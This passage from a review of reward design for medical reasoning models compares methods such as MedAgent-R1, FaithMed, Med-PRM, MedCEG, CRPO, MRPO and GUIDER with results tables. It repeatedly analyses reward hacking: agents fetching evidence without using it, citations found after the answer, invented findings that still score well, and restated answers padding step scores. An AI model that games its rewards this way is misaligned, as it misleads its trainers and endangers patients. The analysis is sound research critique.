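where c is the share of the available specialist reports on those images that the agent obtained. A correct diagnosis earns 10% of its credit with no reports, 55% with a quarter of them and 100% with all of them. Compared with SFT, the agent's accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%. Counting only correct diagnoses for which it had obtained at least half of the test findings, the increase was from 18.8% to 32.5%. The formula rewards obtaining reports, though, and an agent could collect them all and ignore them. (Some developers gate in the opposite direction. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds its reward for citations only when the answer is right.)

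### Supported claims and used evidence

*MedAgent-R1* acknowledges that its reward enforces grounding but not causal faithfulness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation post-rationalised if the model already had its answer and then found a document that agreed. Such a citation can still be correct, in which case the entailment checker would pass it.

MedAgent-R1 tested whether its models used the evidence at all by replacing the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the gated model, 8.4 for the SFT model and 5.2 for the answer-only model. The starting accuracies appear to come from the full datasets instead of the 800 questions in this test, so the exact drops may be off, but the ordering is probably right. The ordering suggests that training the model to support its claims also made it rely more on what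 it retrieved.

That reliance hurts accuracy when a search fails. With empty search results, the gated model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the answer-only model. A doctor might still prefer the gated model if it reported finding nothing, but the test measured only accuracy.

Swapping all the evidence shows whether the answers depend on it overall, but not whether a particular claim came from a particular passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a finer test, in which the experimenter changes a value everywhere it appears in the retrieved passages and runs the model again. In the diabetes case, one could change the trial's 14% to 24%. If the new answer still gave 14%, the figure would have come from the model's memory, even if the original citation was accurate.

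*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared three answer-trained search agents with the model they all started from. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was post-rationalised. Two of the agents did this about as often as the starting model, and the third did it slightly more. These differences are much smaller than the near-doubling of fabrication in the medical study. But the two measures differ, because Khan and Bhuyan studied whether a cited source influenced the answer, and a fabricated claim may have no source at all.

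A reward can include this kind of intervention. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, wanted to prevent what they call tool-call hacking, where an agent runs searches but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. When they replaced an ordinary agent's search results with the single word "content", it still wrote that it had found the information it needed. Their own agent must label each set of results as helpful or not and cite the useful passages. During training, they replace some cited passages with unrelated text and reward the agent if it becomes less likely to call the results helpful.

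The resulting agent scored 45.6 on a set of biomedical questions, while a comparable agent trained with format and answer rewards scored 38.9. But the intervention tests the "helpful" label, so an agent could learn to label results sensibly while still answering from memory. The reward also seems risky for medicine in the reverse case, when the agent has called its results unhelpful. Ma and colleagues then insert an AI-written passage that looks relevant but may be false, and they reward the agent for becoming more likely to call the results helpful.

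*MedAgent-R1* also has more ordinary limits. Its main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with fabrication at 15.2% after SFT, 30.5% with the answer reward and 4.3% with the gate, but nobody has repeated the experiment with a much larger model. The entailment checker caught 84.2% of unsupported claims in a set of 200 examples. It would probably catch fewer in new examples, because the researchers used the same 200 to choose the 0.7 threshold. The checker may also miss a misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat, which can matter as much to a patient as a false statistic.

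### FaithMed: rewarding five steps of evidence-based medicine

Evidence can support a claim and still be wrong for the patient. For example, a trial in adults may not apply to a child. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards more of the process by following five steps from evidence-based medicine, in which doctors base clinical decisions on research they have found and assessed.

| Step | Example of a criterion |
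|---|---|
| Ask | The reasoning identifies the few findings that decide the answer |
| Acquire | The search query keeps details that could change the answer, such as the patient's age group |
| Appraise | Every cited claim matches its passage, without reversing or stretching it |
| Apply | The reasoning checks whether the evidence fits this patient |
| Assess | The reasoning admits uncertainty when the evidence is weak |

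Clinicians helped write the initial criteria, which the researchers turned into 26 yes-or-no items. An AI judge applied these to 300 sample responses. The researchers then merged criteria that tended to go together, rewrote those that rarely applied and removed those that nearly every response passed or failed. After a medical expert's final edits, 15 criteria remained, three for each step of evidence-based medicine.

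In training, the judge scores each turn of the search process on the criteria that apply to it. It scores the first turn on Ask, searches on Acquire, turns that follow search results on Appraise and Apply, and the final answer on Assess as well. The algorithm compares each turn with turns from other rollouts that had similar information available. The advantage for a turn is

A = A(answer) + 0.05 × A(turn)

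Because the weight is so small, poor use of evidence barely reduces the reward for a right answer. If a turn's answer advantage is +1 and its process advantage is −1, the total is still +0.95, whereas the gate in *MedAgent-R1* would have withheld the accuracy credit. The process term probably matters most when all the rollouts for a question are right or all are wrong, because it is then the only training signal.

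The table gives average accuracy in percent across seven medical benchmarks, for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Rewards | 1.7B | 1.7B after SFT | 4B | 4B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Answer only | 41.0 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Answer and whole-response process | 41.5 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Answer and step-level process | 47.8 | 47.1 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

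Without SFT, step-level rewards added an average of 5.8 points over the answer reward alone, but after SFT they added only about 1.6. More than half of the 4B model's gain without SFT came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Outside medicine, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared a plain answer reward with three process rewards for search agents and found that the answer reward did as well or better in most settings. Developers shouldn't count on process rewards to improve accuracy, even if they improve the reasoning.

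The comparison with whole-response rewards is more informative because both versions use process criteria. Suppose one rollout starts with a good search but misreads the results, meeting all 5 criteria for its first turn and 2 of 9 for its second. Another starts with a vague search but reads the results well, meeting 2 of 5 and then 7 of 9. If the reward is the share of all criteria met, the second rollout scores higher, with 9 of 14 against 7 of 14, and training makes its vague search more likely. Step-level rewards compare the two searches with each other and favour the better one. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared similar turns but still gave each turn the score for the whole response, they saw only a limited improvement.

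FaithMed also improved the reasoning by its own criteria. The 4B model met 26.1% of the Appraise criteria before training, 36.4% after training with whole-response rewards and 48.5% with step-level rewards. The researchers don't report these scores for answer-only training, so it's unclear whether that training would have improved or worsened the use of evidence. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the scores. A newer model from the same company gave similar averages, but the two agreed only moderately on individual criteria (a kappa of 0.52).

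Some criteria also reward visible signs of careful thinking that a policy could learn to imitate. One of the Assess criteria, meant to prevent premature closure, requires the reasoning to name a tempting diagnosis, find a clue against it and switch to a better one. A model that considers the right diagnosis first and has good evidence for it would fail this criterion, but it could pass by routinely adding a wrong first guess and rejecting it.

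## Rewarding individual reasoning steps

*FaithMed* scores each turn of a search. Ordinary written reasoning divides more naturally into smaller steps, usually sentences or numbered points. A process reward model is a second model that reads a question and a response and scores each step, typically with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the step is to be correct.

Suppose a response about the man with painful urination has four steps. It notes the white cells and the negative culture, invents the urethral discharge, mentions the unprotected sex, and concludes chlamydia. A good scorer might give these steps 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.85. Their average is 0.70, which is fairly high for a response with an invented symptom. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score instead, so the whole response gets 0.10.

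Developers can use the scores to select answers or to train the policy. To select an answer, they can sample many responses to one question and return either the answer from the highest-scoring response or the answer with the highest total score across responses. To train the policy, they can fine-tune it on the highest-scoring responses or use the scores as a reward.

The idea of rewarding individual reasoning steps comes from mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers for maths word problems, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues trained a scorer on steps that people had labelled by hand. Steps are harder to judge in medicine. A reader can usually check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but a medical step may rest on a fact that appears nowhere in the text. It may also have exceptions, as with "Give doxycycline for chlamydia",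 which can be sensible for a man but is a bad idea for a pregnant woman. Some of the worst errors are omissions, which leave no step to score.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, found that scorers trained to check mathematics transfer poorly to medicine. The best one that passed their control test caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps in medical reasoning. A scorer they trained on medical reasoning transferred much better to mathematics, ranking fourth of ten on two benchmarks.

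### Estimating a step from what happens next

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and doctors cost more than most annotators. A cheaper method, also from mathematics, is to stop a response after a given step and have a model finish it several times. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does.

In medicine, a false reasoning step can easily lead to the correct answer. Suppose a model invents the finding "He has a urethral discharge" and seven of eight continuations from that step correctly reach chlamydia. The step gets a soft label of 0.88. The true statement that tuberculosis can put white cells in the urine may lead several continuations to a wrong answer, so perhaps only three of eight succeed and it gets 0.38. Hard labels are no better, since a step gets 1 if any continuation succeeds, and both steps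 qualify. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time.

Yun and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, in which a sound early step on a difficult question gets a low label because the model can't finish the problem. Both mistakes occur because the method measures how much a step helps a particular model reach the answer. It is therefore still an answer reward, applied at each step instead of only at the end.

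### Checking steps against documents

For *Med-PRM*, Yun and colleagues had a large language model label each reasoning step as correct or incorrect using the question, the right answer and retrieved medical documents. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict those labels using the question and documents, but not the right answer. The labelled dataset cost less than $20.

With weighted voting, the scorer helped an 8-billion-parameter policy reach 79.2% on MedQA, compared with 70.9% for the model it started from. That gain overstates the scorer's contribution because it also reflects up to 64 attempts per question and, apparently, some fine-tuning of the policy. A fairer comparison is with the best earlier medical scorer of the same size, which was trained on whether steps later led to success. *Med-PRM* beat it by an average of 2.4 points across seven benchmarks.

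Retrieval is the weak point. The system searches once, using the question and a piece of reasoning as the query, and keeps only about 3,000 tokens of the results. If the reasoning mentions a urethral discharge, the search may well return a passage saying that discharge is common in chlamydia. The passage is accurate, but it can't show that the man in the question has a discharge. And if the retrieved text leaves out an exception to a rule, the scorer has to supply it.

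Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier called Med-TIV that can search again whenever it meets a doubtful claim. It reads a response, then writes queries and reads the results until it can judge whether the response contains any error, and it writes a critique explaining the verdict. Using Med-TIV to choose among 32 responses raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by a relative 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA. (A relative gain of 23.5% would be a rise from 60% to 74%.) Med-TIV also matched earlier scorers with an eighth as many responses to choose from.

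Med-TIV's own reward multiplies a score for the right verdict by a score for the right format, and it ignores the critique. A verifier can therefore earn full reward by rejecting a response for a bad reason, just as a model rewarded only for its final answer can earn full reward despite bad reasoning.

Its labels also cover whole responses instead of steps. They come from the *Med-PRM* dataset. Zhang and colleagues call them human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues describe a process in which AI models wrote the reasoning and labelled its steps. If a response counts as correct whenever its final answer is right, the verifier will learn to accept invented discharges.

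### Matching a graph of required evidence

A developer can list the evidence that good reasoning should contain and check how much of it appears, instead of judging each step separately. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this for about 10,000 clinical questions in *MedCEG*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain each case and kept the first explanation that reached the right answer. Three other models broke the explanation into relations such as "negative culture – suggests – organism that routine cultures miss", and the researchers kept relations that at least two models had found. They then worked backwards from the diagnosis, removing any shortcuts and everything that didn't lead to it, to produce a "critical evidence graph".

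During training, another model extracts a graph from each response, and three scores compare it with the critical one:

- Node coverage is how closely the response's concepts match the required concepts, on average. For each required concept, the score uses the most similar concept in the response.
- Structural correctness is the share of required relations that the response states.
- Chain completeness is the share of required relations that the response states and that join up in a single connected piece.

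Suppose the critical graph for the urinary case has five concepts and four relations. White cells and the negative culture each suggest an organism that routine cultures miss. Such an organism suggests chlamydia, and unprotected sex makes chlamydia more likely. The table shows scores for four responses, with equal weights for the average.

| Response | Concepts | Relations | Chain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
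| States all four relations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never connects the missed organism with chlamydia | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Says only that each of the five concepts is "relevant to the case" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| States all four relations, invents a discharge, and blames lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis for the white cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second response mentions everything, but the missing link splits its chain in two. Chain completeness detects this gap well because it counts only two of the four relations as connected.

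The last two rows show how a policy could inflate the scores. Listing every concept earns full node coverage, and node coverage gives some credit even for loosely related terms. The other two scores limit the gain from listing concepts, but a policy can inflate them too by asserting as many relations as it can. All three scores measure recall, the share of required items that are present, so extra claims don't lower them, even when the claims are false. The last response could also give syphilis as its answer and keep its full reasoning score, because Mu and colleagues add the answer reward separately.

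The reward could also measure precision, the share of the response's relations that belong to the graph. The last response would score 0.5. But precision would also penalise a response that considers gonorrhoea and explains why it is less likely, as a doctor might, because that reasoning isn't in the graph. The required evidence is only what one AI-written explanation happened to include.

*MedCEG* seems to have worked reasonably well. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 72.0% to 75.4% on MedQA and from 28.7% to 31.6% on open-ended cases from published reports. Removing the chain score lowered accuracy more than removing either of the other two, and using the answer reward without the graph scores gave only marginal gains.

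Mu and colleagues also checked the reasoning separately from the reward. Three AI judges rated 2,000 responses with correct answers from each model on five qualities. *MedCEG* averaged 8.64, against 7.89 for the next best model. AlphaMed, the model trained only on answers, did worst and scored as low as 0.98 for logical coherence. Human experts rated 500 of the responses, and the judges' average was within half a point of theirs 73.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that *MedCEG* writes better explanations than AlphaMed, but *MedCEG* had also learned from worked explanations, so the graph reward is not the only possible cause of the difference.

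### Scoring by the likelihood of the right answer

A step can also earn a reward for raising the probability a language model assigns to the correct diagnosis, much like the information gain in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*. Some earlier search agents took this probability from the policy itself. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead used a separate model that stays frozen during training, because the policy's probabilities for the same document shift as it learns.

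Freezing the scorer improved a 3-billion-parameter policy's average score on four diagnosis benchmarks. The policy reached 21.3 when it scored itself and 24.7 with a frozen scorer of the same size, compared with 19.6 for an answer-only agent. A frozen scorer with 32 billion parameters did only slightly better (25.2), and one trained for medicine did no better than a general one. Miao and colleagues conclude that judging whether evidence makes a diagnosis more likely doesn't require medical expertise.

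*C-MIG* rewards two kinds of step. One is the short summary of useful findings that the policy writes after each search. The summary earns a reward if it raises the likelihood of the right diagnosis enough compared with other summaries in the batch. A summary that only names the right diagnosis, such as "chlamydia", would presumably also score very well.

Miao and colleagues noticed that a policy could search badly at first to make its next search look like a big improvement, so they give no search reward unless the first search raises the likelihood of the right diagnosis. But their formula still compares each search's gain with the previous search's gain, so a policy can still do better with a weaker first search. Suppose the frozen model's average log-probability for the right diagnosis goes from −2.0 to −1.2 after one search and to −0.6 after another. The gains are 0.8 and 0.6, and the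 reward is zero because the second gain is smaller. If the values instead go from −2.0 to −1.9 to −0.6, the gains are 0.1 and 1.3, and the policy gets a reward even though it ends at the same log-probability.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model may pass on its clinical blind spots, and they had no clinicians rate the reasoning.

A few medical tasks don't need a learned scorer because their rules are complete enough for a program to check the steps, but most diagnosis lacks such rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* covers one of these tasks, assessing bias in medical studies, where written criteria specify each decision. Rewarding the steps produced F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than rewarding only the final label.

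### What step scorers miss

*MedPRMBench* tests scorers directly. Zheng and colleagues took questions from seven medical datasets and wrote out a correct chain of reasoning for each. Language models then inserted errors of 14 types:

| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundant step; circular argument |
| Soundness | Wrong medical fact; contradiction between steps; ignored patient context; overconfident claim; missing safety check; invented finding; reversed order of cause or time |
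| Sensitivity | Missing prerequisite; irrelevant distractor; dismissed alternatives; altered number; narrowed differential diagnosis |

In one example, step 5 of the corrupted reasoning contains an invented blood test result, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it. The final diagnosis, immature teratoma (a type of tumour), is still correct.

Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. On a sample of 5,763 steps, independent annotators agreed fairly well about which were wrong (a kappa of 0.69). The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted reasoning chain. The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 questions that did not meet this requirement. The benchmark may therefore lack the errors a developer would most want to test, those that doctors can detect but AI models can't.

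The main score averages two F1 scores, one for spotting wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. The best general model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%, though stronger general models have come out since, and the smaller open models averaged about 54%. *Med-PRM*'s scorer got 56.1%. It caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also flagged many correct ones. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones, so using it as a reward would penalise most steps, right or wrong.

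A scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on 6,870 similar questions reached 86.6%. It caught 75.7% of wrong steps and wrongly flagged only 2.0% of correct chains. The same process created its training and test errors, so it would probably do worse on errors that a policy makes naturally.

Even with that advantage, the scorer was weak on omissions. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. A policy trained against it could skip a prerequisite undetected almost half the time. Adding examples of missing safety checks to the training data raised detection of them by 20.2 points but slightly increased false alarms, so better data could help a lot.

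The scores were only modestly useful for choosing answers. Picking the response with the best score did worse than a plain majority vote in five of six tests. Using the scores to weight the vote improved accuracy in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Spotting planted errors is also a narrower skill than judging quality. The scorer in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025) distinguished good notes from notes with errors 98.8% of the time, but picked the note that physicians preferred 56.2% of the time.

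### CRPO: a layout that resembles clinical reasoning

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, wanted to reward accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness without a second model or any human labels. Their method, clinical-objective relative policy optimisation (CRPO), uses GRPO with this reward:

R = 10 × accuracy + clinical reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

The accuracy term gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The consistency term discourages irrelevant text, such as a switch into another language. The clinical reasoning term gives 1 point if the response has a diagnostic section, divided into intuitive and analytical thinking, followed by a conclusion. It adds 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the diagnostic section.

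This is a more elaborate format reward that doesn't check facts. A response could put the invented discharge in the diagnostic section, cite it in the conclusion, choose chlamydia and receive the maximum score of 12. The reward also scores the response as a whole instead of its individual steps.

When a question is easy enough that the policy gets every rollout right, layout alone determines the update, despite the weight of 10 on accuracy. For example, if all five rollouts are right but one conclusion doesn't refer back, the rewards are 12, 12, 12, 12 and 11.5. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.5 for the first four and −2 for the last.

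Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and with CRPO, with and without SFT first in each case. Separate AI judges counted the accurate, relevant medical claims and the hallucinated claims in each response. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two counts.

| Training | MedQA accuracy | Accurate claims | Hallucinated claims | Hallucinated per 100 accurate |
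|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 | 17.7 |
| CRPO | 52.4% | 9.28 | 1.06 | 11.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| SFT, then CRPO | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 | 5.9 |

Ordinary GRPO made hallucination noticeably worse, much as the answer reward did in *MedAgent-R1*. CRPO reversed most of the increase in hallucinations per accurate claim, but every trained model still hallucinated more per response than the untrained one. Length probably explains part of CRPO's advantage, because GRPO shortened responses more than CRPO did, and longer responses have room for more claims, both accurate and hallucinated.

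Gu and colleagues measured reasoning quality independently of CRPO's reward, which doesn't include these counts. But no human checked the judges, and they say human evaluation is still needed. The results suggest that a layout can prompt a model to mention more of the patient's findings. With longer training, though, the model might start making up findings, since a made-up finding earns the same half point as a real one.

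### MRPO: penalising early mistakes about images

When a model answers a question about a medical image, its first reasoning steps usually describe the picture, so a mistake there can lead to errors in all the later steps. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on open-ended medical image questions, using GPT-5-mini to judge each sentence of their reasoning. The earlier the first invalid sentence came, the more often the final answer was wrong. Among wrong answers, an earlier first error also tended to be followed by a higher share of invalid sentences. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, since a model that can't read an image will make mistakes from the start, but it is also plausible that early errors cause later ones.

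*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) gives credit for individual looks at an image. In one case, an untrained model kept enlarging the same central region and answered wrongly after four looks. The trained model checked the fat around the intestine, decided from what it saw to inspect the intestinal wall, and answered correctly after two looks. The paper compares the models' looks in this much detail for only two cases.

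Jung and colleagues' method, medical reasoning-aware policy optimisation (MRPO), starts from a GRPO advantage A. The reward behind A combines the similarity of the answer to the reference, the share of valid steps, and a penalty for responses with fewer than 4 or more than 10 steps. If the answer is right, every token gets A as usual. If the answer is wrong, each valid step gets +|A|, and an invalid step at position k of K gets

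−exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) × |A|

In a five-step response, an invalid first step gets −2.72 times |A|. The multipliers for invalid steps in the second through fifth positions are −2.12, −1.65, −1.28 and −1. So if a model's first sentence places a shadow in the wrong lung, the update penalizes that sentence most.

MRPO would make the true remark about tuberculosis more likely despite the wrong answer, provided the judge rated it valid. When the answer is right, MRPO doesn't single out invalid steps, on the grounds that they did no material harm, so the invented discharge would only lower the response's average.

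The definition of "valid" is also loose. A step passes if it agrees with a reference explanation or contributes to the right answer, and naming the right answer counts as contributing. If the right answer were pneumonia, a policy could write "The answer is pneumonia" four times and get full marks for its reasoning.

Across eight benchmarks, MRPO's average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO's, depending on the starting model. MRPO had a larger effect on where the reasoning first went wrong. The table gives the share of first errors that fell in the first 40% of the response, according to three judges.

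| Judge | Untrained | GRPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.6% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |

The headline drop from 58.6% to 13.4% comes more from GRPO than from the new penalty. GRPO alone reduced the figure to 21.6%, apparently with the same rewards. GPT-5-mini was the judge in both training and this evaluation. With the other two judges, MRPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from 8.2 points to 4.7 and 6.6, so the policy probably wasn't just learning what GPT-5-mini scores highly.

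The measurement is only partly independent of the reward because all three judges applied the criteria that MRPO had trained on. The only human check came from one medical student, who agreed with GPT-5-mini on 84.8% of 355 steps from an untrained model. The shares of early, middle and late first errors add up to 100% for each model, so they show that first errors came later, but not how many responses had no errors.

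## Rewards derived from clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines provide a standard for scoring reasoning steps, because committees of doctors have set out in them which findings matter and what to do about each. A developer can turn a guideline into a sequence of conditions and actions, then reward a model for following it.

### From a guideline to a path

When a patient has chest pain, a doctor following a guideline first decides whether the patient might have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. If so, the doctor estimates the patient's risk and uses it to decide whether to order a high-sensitivity troponin test.

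Bhatt and Zitnik use this example to introduce two difficulties with rewarding paths. One, which they call path multiplicity, is that several valid paths can lead to the same decision. A reward based only on the British troponin guideline, for instance, would penalise a model that took the Brazilian guideline's route to the same advice.

The other difficulty is that a valid path may not settle the answer for a particular patient. A path can properly end at "measure troponin", but the doctor still won't know from it whether a patient with a normal first result can go home.

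In another example, an exam question describes a 72-year-old woman with widespread small-cell lung cancer that has progressed after two rounds of chemotherapy. Her performance status is 3, meaning she spends more than half of the day in bed or a chair. The relevant conditions are relapse and poor performance status, and the guideline recommends palliative care, with the option of single-drug chemotherapy or radiotherapy. The answer options include this recommendation, palliative care alone, and palliative care with possible chemotherapy, targeted therapy or radiotherapy. A model can identify both conditions correctly and still pick the wrong one of these three options.

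### Testing whether models follow guidelines

The lung cancer question comes from *MedGUIDE*, a benchmark that Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built from 55 decision trees from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). GPT-4o listed every route through each tree, and language models then invented a patient to fit each route. The end points of the tree became the answer options. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained. The usual score is weighted accuracy, in which a question with n options has a weight proportional to 1 − 1/n, so questions with more options count for more.

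The questions vary in quality. In one published example, the correct answer to a question about which consolidation therapy is appropriate for a man with leukaemia is arsenic trioxide, but the case description already includes the plan to start it as consolidation therapy. MedGUIDE's accuracy score also depends only on the end of the path.

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score the path as well. They used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees and to write 42,353 cases. The tested model receives the guideline and the case, then writes out its path. An AI judge rates how well each step matches each reference step, and an algorithm finds the best alignment that keeps the steps in order. The path's score is the average mismatch, so lower is better.

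Accuracy did not reliably indicate how closely a model's reasoning followed the guideline path. GPT-5.4 had the lowest mismatch with the path (28.4%) but made the right decision only 63.1% of the time. A large Qwen model was the most accurate, at 75.8%, with a mismatch of 41.2%. Two versions of a smaller Qwen model were equally accurate, at 63.0%, but the version trained to think at length had a mismatch of 50.2%, against 34.3% for the other. Some of that difference may be due to style, since a wordier model writes more steps that match nothing in the path.

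Two human annotators agreed with the cost measure on 90% of pairs of paths, as often as they agreed with each other. Like the measure, however, the annotators compared each path with a single reference, so their agreement doesn't show that the measure scores valid alternatives fairly.

### MedGuideX: running the guideline as a program

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned guidelines into code. GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from 841 US documents and drafted a decision tree for each recommendation. A converter then turned the trees that passed automated checks into 2,793 short Python functions. Each function takes a patient's details, follows the branches that apply, and returns the recommended action.

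In the first stage of training, the model imitated explanations that described the path executed through the guideline. Some explanations covered counterfactual cases, in which one finding changes and the model has to work out the new recommendation. In the second stage, GRPO rewarded the model for giving the correct action in the required format, but the reward did not check whether its reasoning followed the guideline's path.

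The average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model on four outside benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. Among simpler uses of the same guidelines, retrieving relevant passages added only 0.8 points, and fine-tuning on the raw text lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. Running the code itself also seems to help. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote the training answers by reading the guideline, the resulting model scored 2.2 points lower on diagnoses from case reports and 1.3 points lower on MedQA.

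Shen and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasoning with points from an AI judge for consistency with a retrieved guideline, and average accuracy fell to 56.2%. Two problems could each explain the fall: a response could earn these points with a wrong answer, and the guideline was sometimes chosen only because it shared words with the case.

A further test used guidelines that MedGuideX hadn't trained on and supplied the relevant passage. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases, made two edited versions of each, and labelled the right actions. MedGuideX chose the right action 68.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the model it started from. Two AI judges checked whether the written path supported the right action. They passed 59% to 60% of MedGuideX's responses and 50% to 52% of the original model's.

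So the model got more actions right and wrote more sound paths after training, but about one in eight of its right actions lacked a sound path both before and after.

Two physicians strongly preferred MedGuideX's reasoning to GPT-5.0's, especially for completeness. This is weak evidence that MedGuideX's reasoning is better overall, because the researchers had selected cases in which it looked better.

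The code can also be wrong. One function, for collecting urine from children, could recommend both a clean-catch sample and a catheter, although the guideline reserves the catheter for children who can't reliably give a clean-catch sample. Automated checks missed the error because they tested whether the function ran and matched its tree, and the tree itself misrepresented the guideline.

Path multiplicity was also a problem for one version of the reward, which required the model to infer a hidden fact about the patient. In 1,123 of 4,623 records with a yes-or-no hidden fact, both answers fitted the evidence, but the reward accepted only the recorded one. The final model didn't use this reward.

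### How GUIDER scores a path

Bhatt and Zitnik wanted to reward the path during reinforcement learning without insisting on a single one. Their method, GUIDER, uses one language model in two roles with different prompts. As the "controller", it proposes paths. As the policy, it writes its own short path and an answer, without access to the proposals. For each training question, the method works as follows:

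1. The controller writes four candidate paths.
2. Each candidate gets a coverage score s, which is the share of steps in the guideline's reference path that it contains, multiplied by a scale.
3. Each candidate gets a weight w, equal to exp(s/τ) divided by the sum of exp(s/τ) over all the candidates. The temperature τ is 0.2, which strongly favours candidates with high coverage.
4. A program measures the agreement J between the policy's path and each candidate. J is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in either.
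5. The process credit is the sum of w × s × J over the candidates.
6. The total reward is 1 + 0.2 × process credit if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

The controller also learns to imitate the reference path in the same update. This changes the policy too, because the controller and policy share all their parameters.

Suppose the reference path for the woman with lung cancer has two steps, relapse and poor performance status, and the policy writes "Relapse; poor performance status". The table uses two candidates and a scale of 1 to keep the arithmetic short. Bhatt and Zitnik don't give the scale they used.

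| Candidate path | Coverage | Weight | Agreement | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Relapse; low performance status" | 1.0 | 0.92 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.55 |
| "Newly diagnosed extensive small-cell cancer; poor performance status" | 0.5 | 0.08 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 0.01 |

The process credit is about 0.57. If the policy chooses the right option, its reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.57, or about 1.11. If it chooses palliative care alone, its reward is 0, even if its path is identical to the guideline's.

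When every rollout in a group reaches the right answer, the path bonus alone determines the update. The bonus is small, but GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.

### What the training comparisons found

Bhatt and Zitnik trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways, mostly on MedGUIDE questions. Adherence is GPT-5.4's rating of how well the model's written path matches the guideline's, apparently rescaled to a 100-point scale.

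| Training | Weighted accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitate answers, then answer reward | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate answers and one path | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate answers and one path, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| CRPO | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| FaithMed | 77.8 | 66.9 |
| MRPO | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on answers alone improved accuracy by 27.8 points but adherence by only 7.3. A model can evidently learn which treatment goes with which patient while writing a path that doesn't match the guideline's.

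Imitating one path led to much better adherence but much worse accuracy than imitating answers. Bhatt and Zitnik attribute this to the path–answer gap and to committing the model to one path. Another possible explanation is that the answer is a single letter after many words of path, so training may have mostly improved the model's imitation of the path. MedGuideX also imitated one path per case, and its accuracy improved even before reinforcement learning, so single-path imitation doesn't always reduce accuracy.

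GUIDER had the highest accuracy and adherence. Its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than that of training with an answer reward and 3.3 points higher than that of MRPO, the best of the three competing methods. The competing methods were somewhat less accurate than training with an answer reward, but their adherence was at least 12 points higher.

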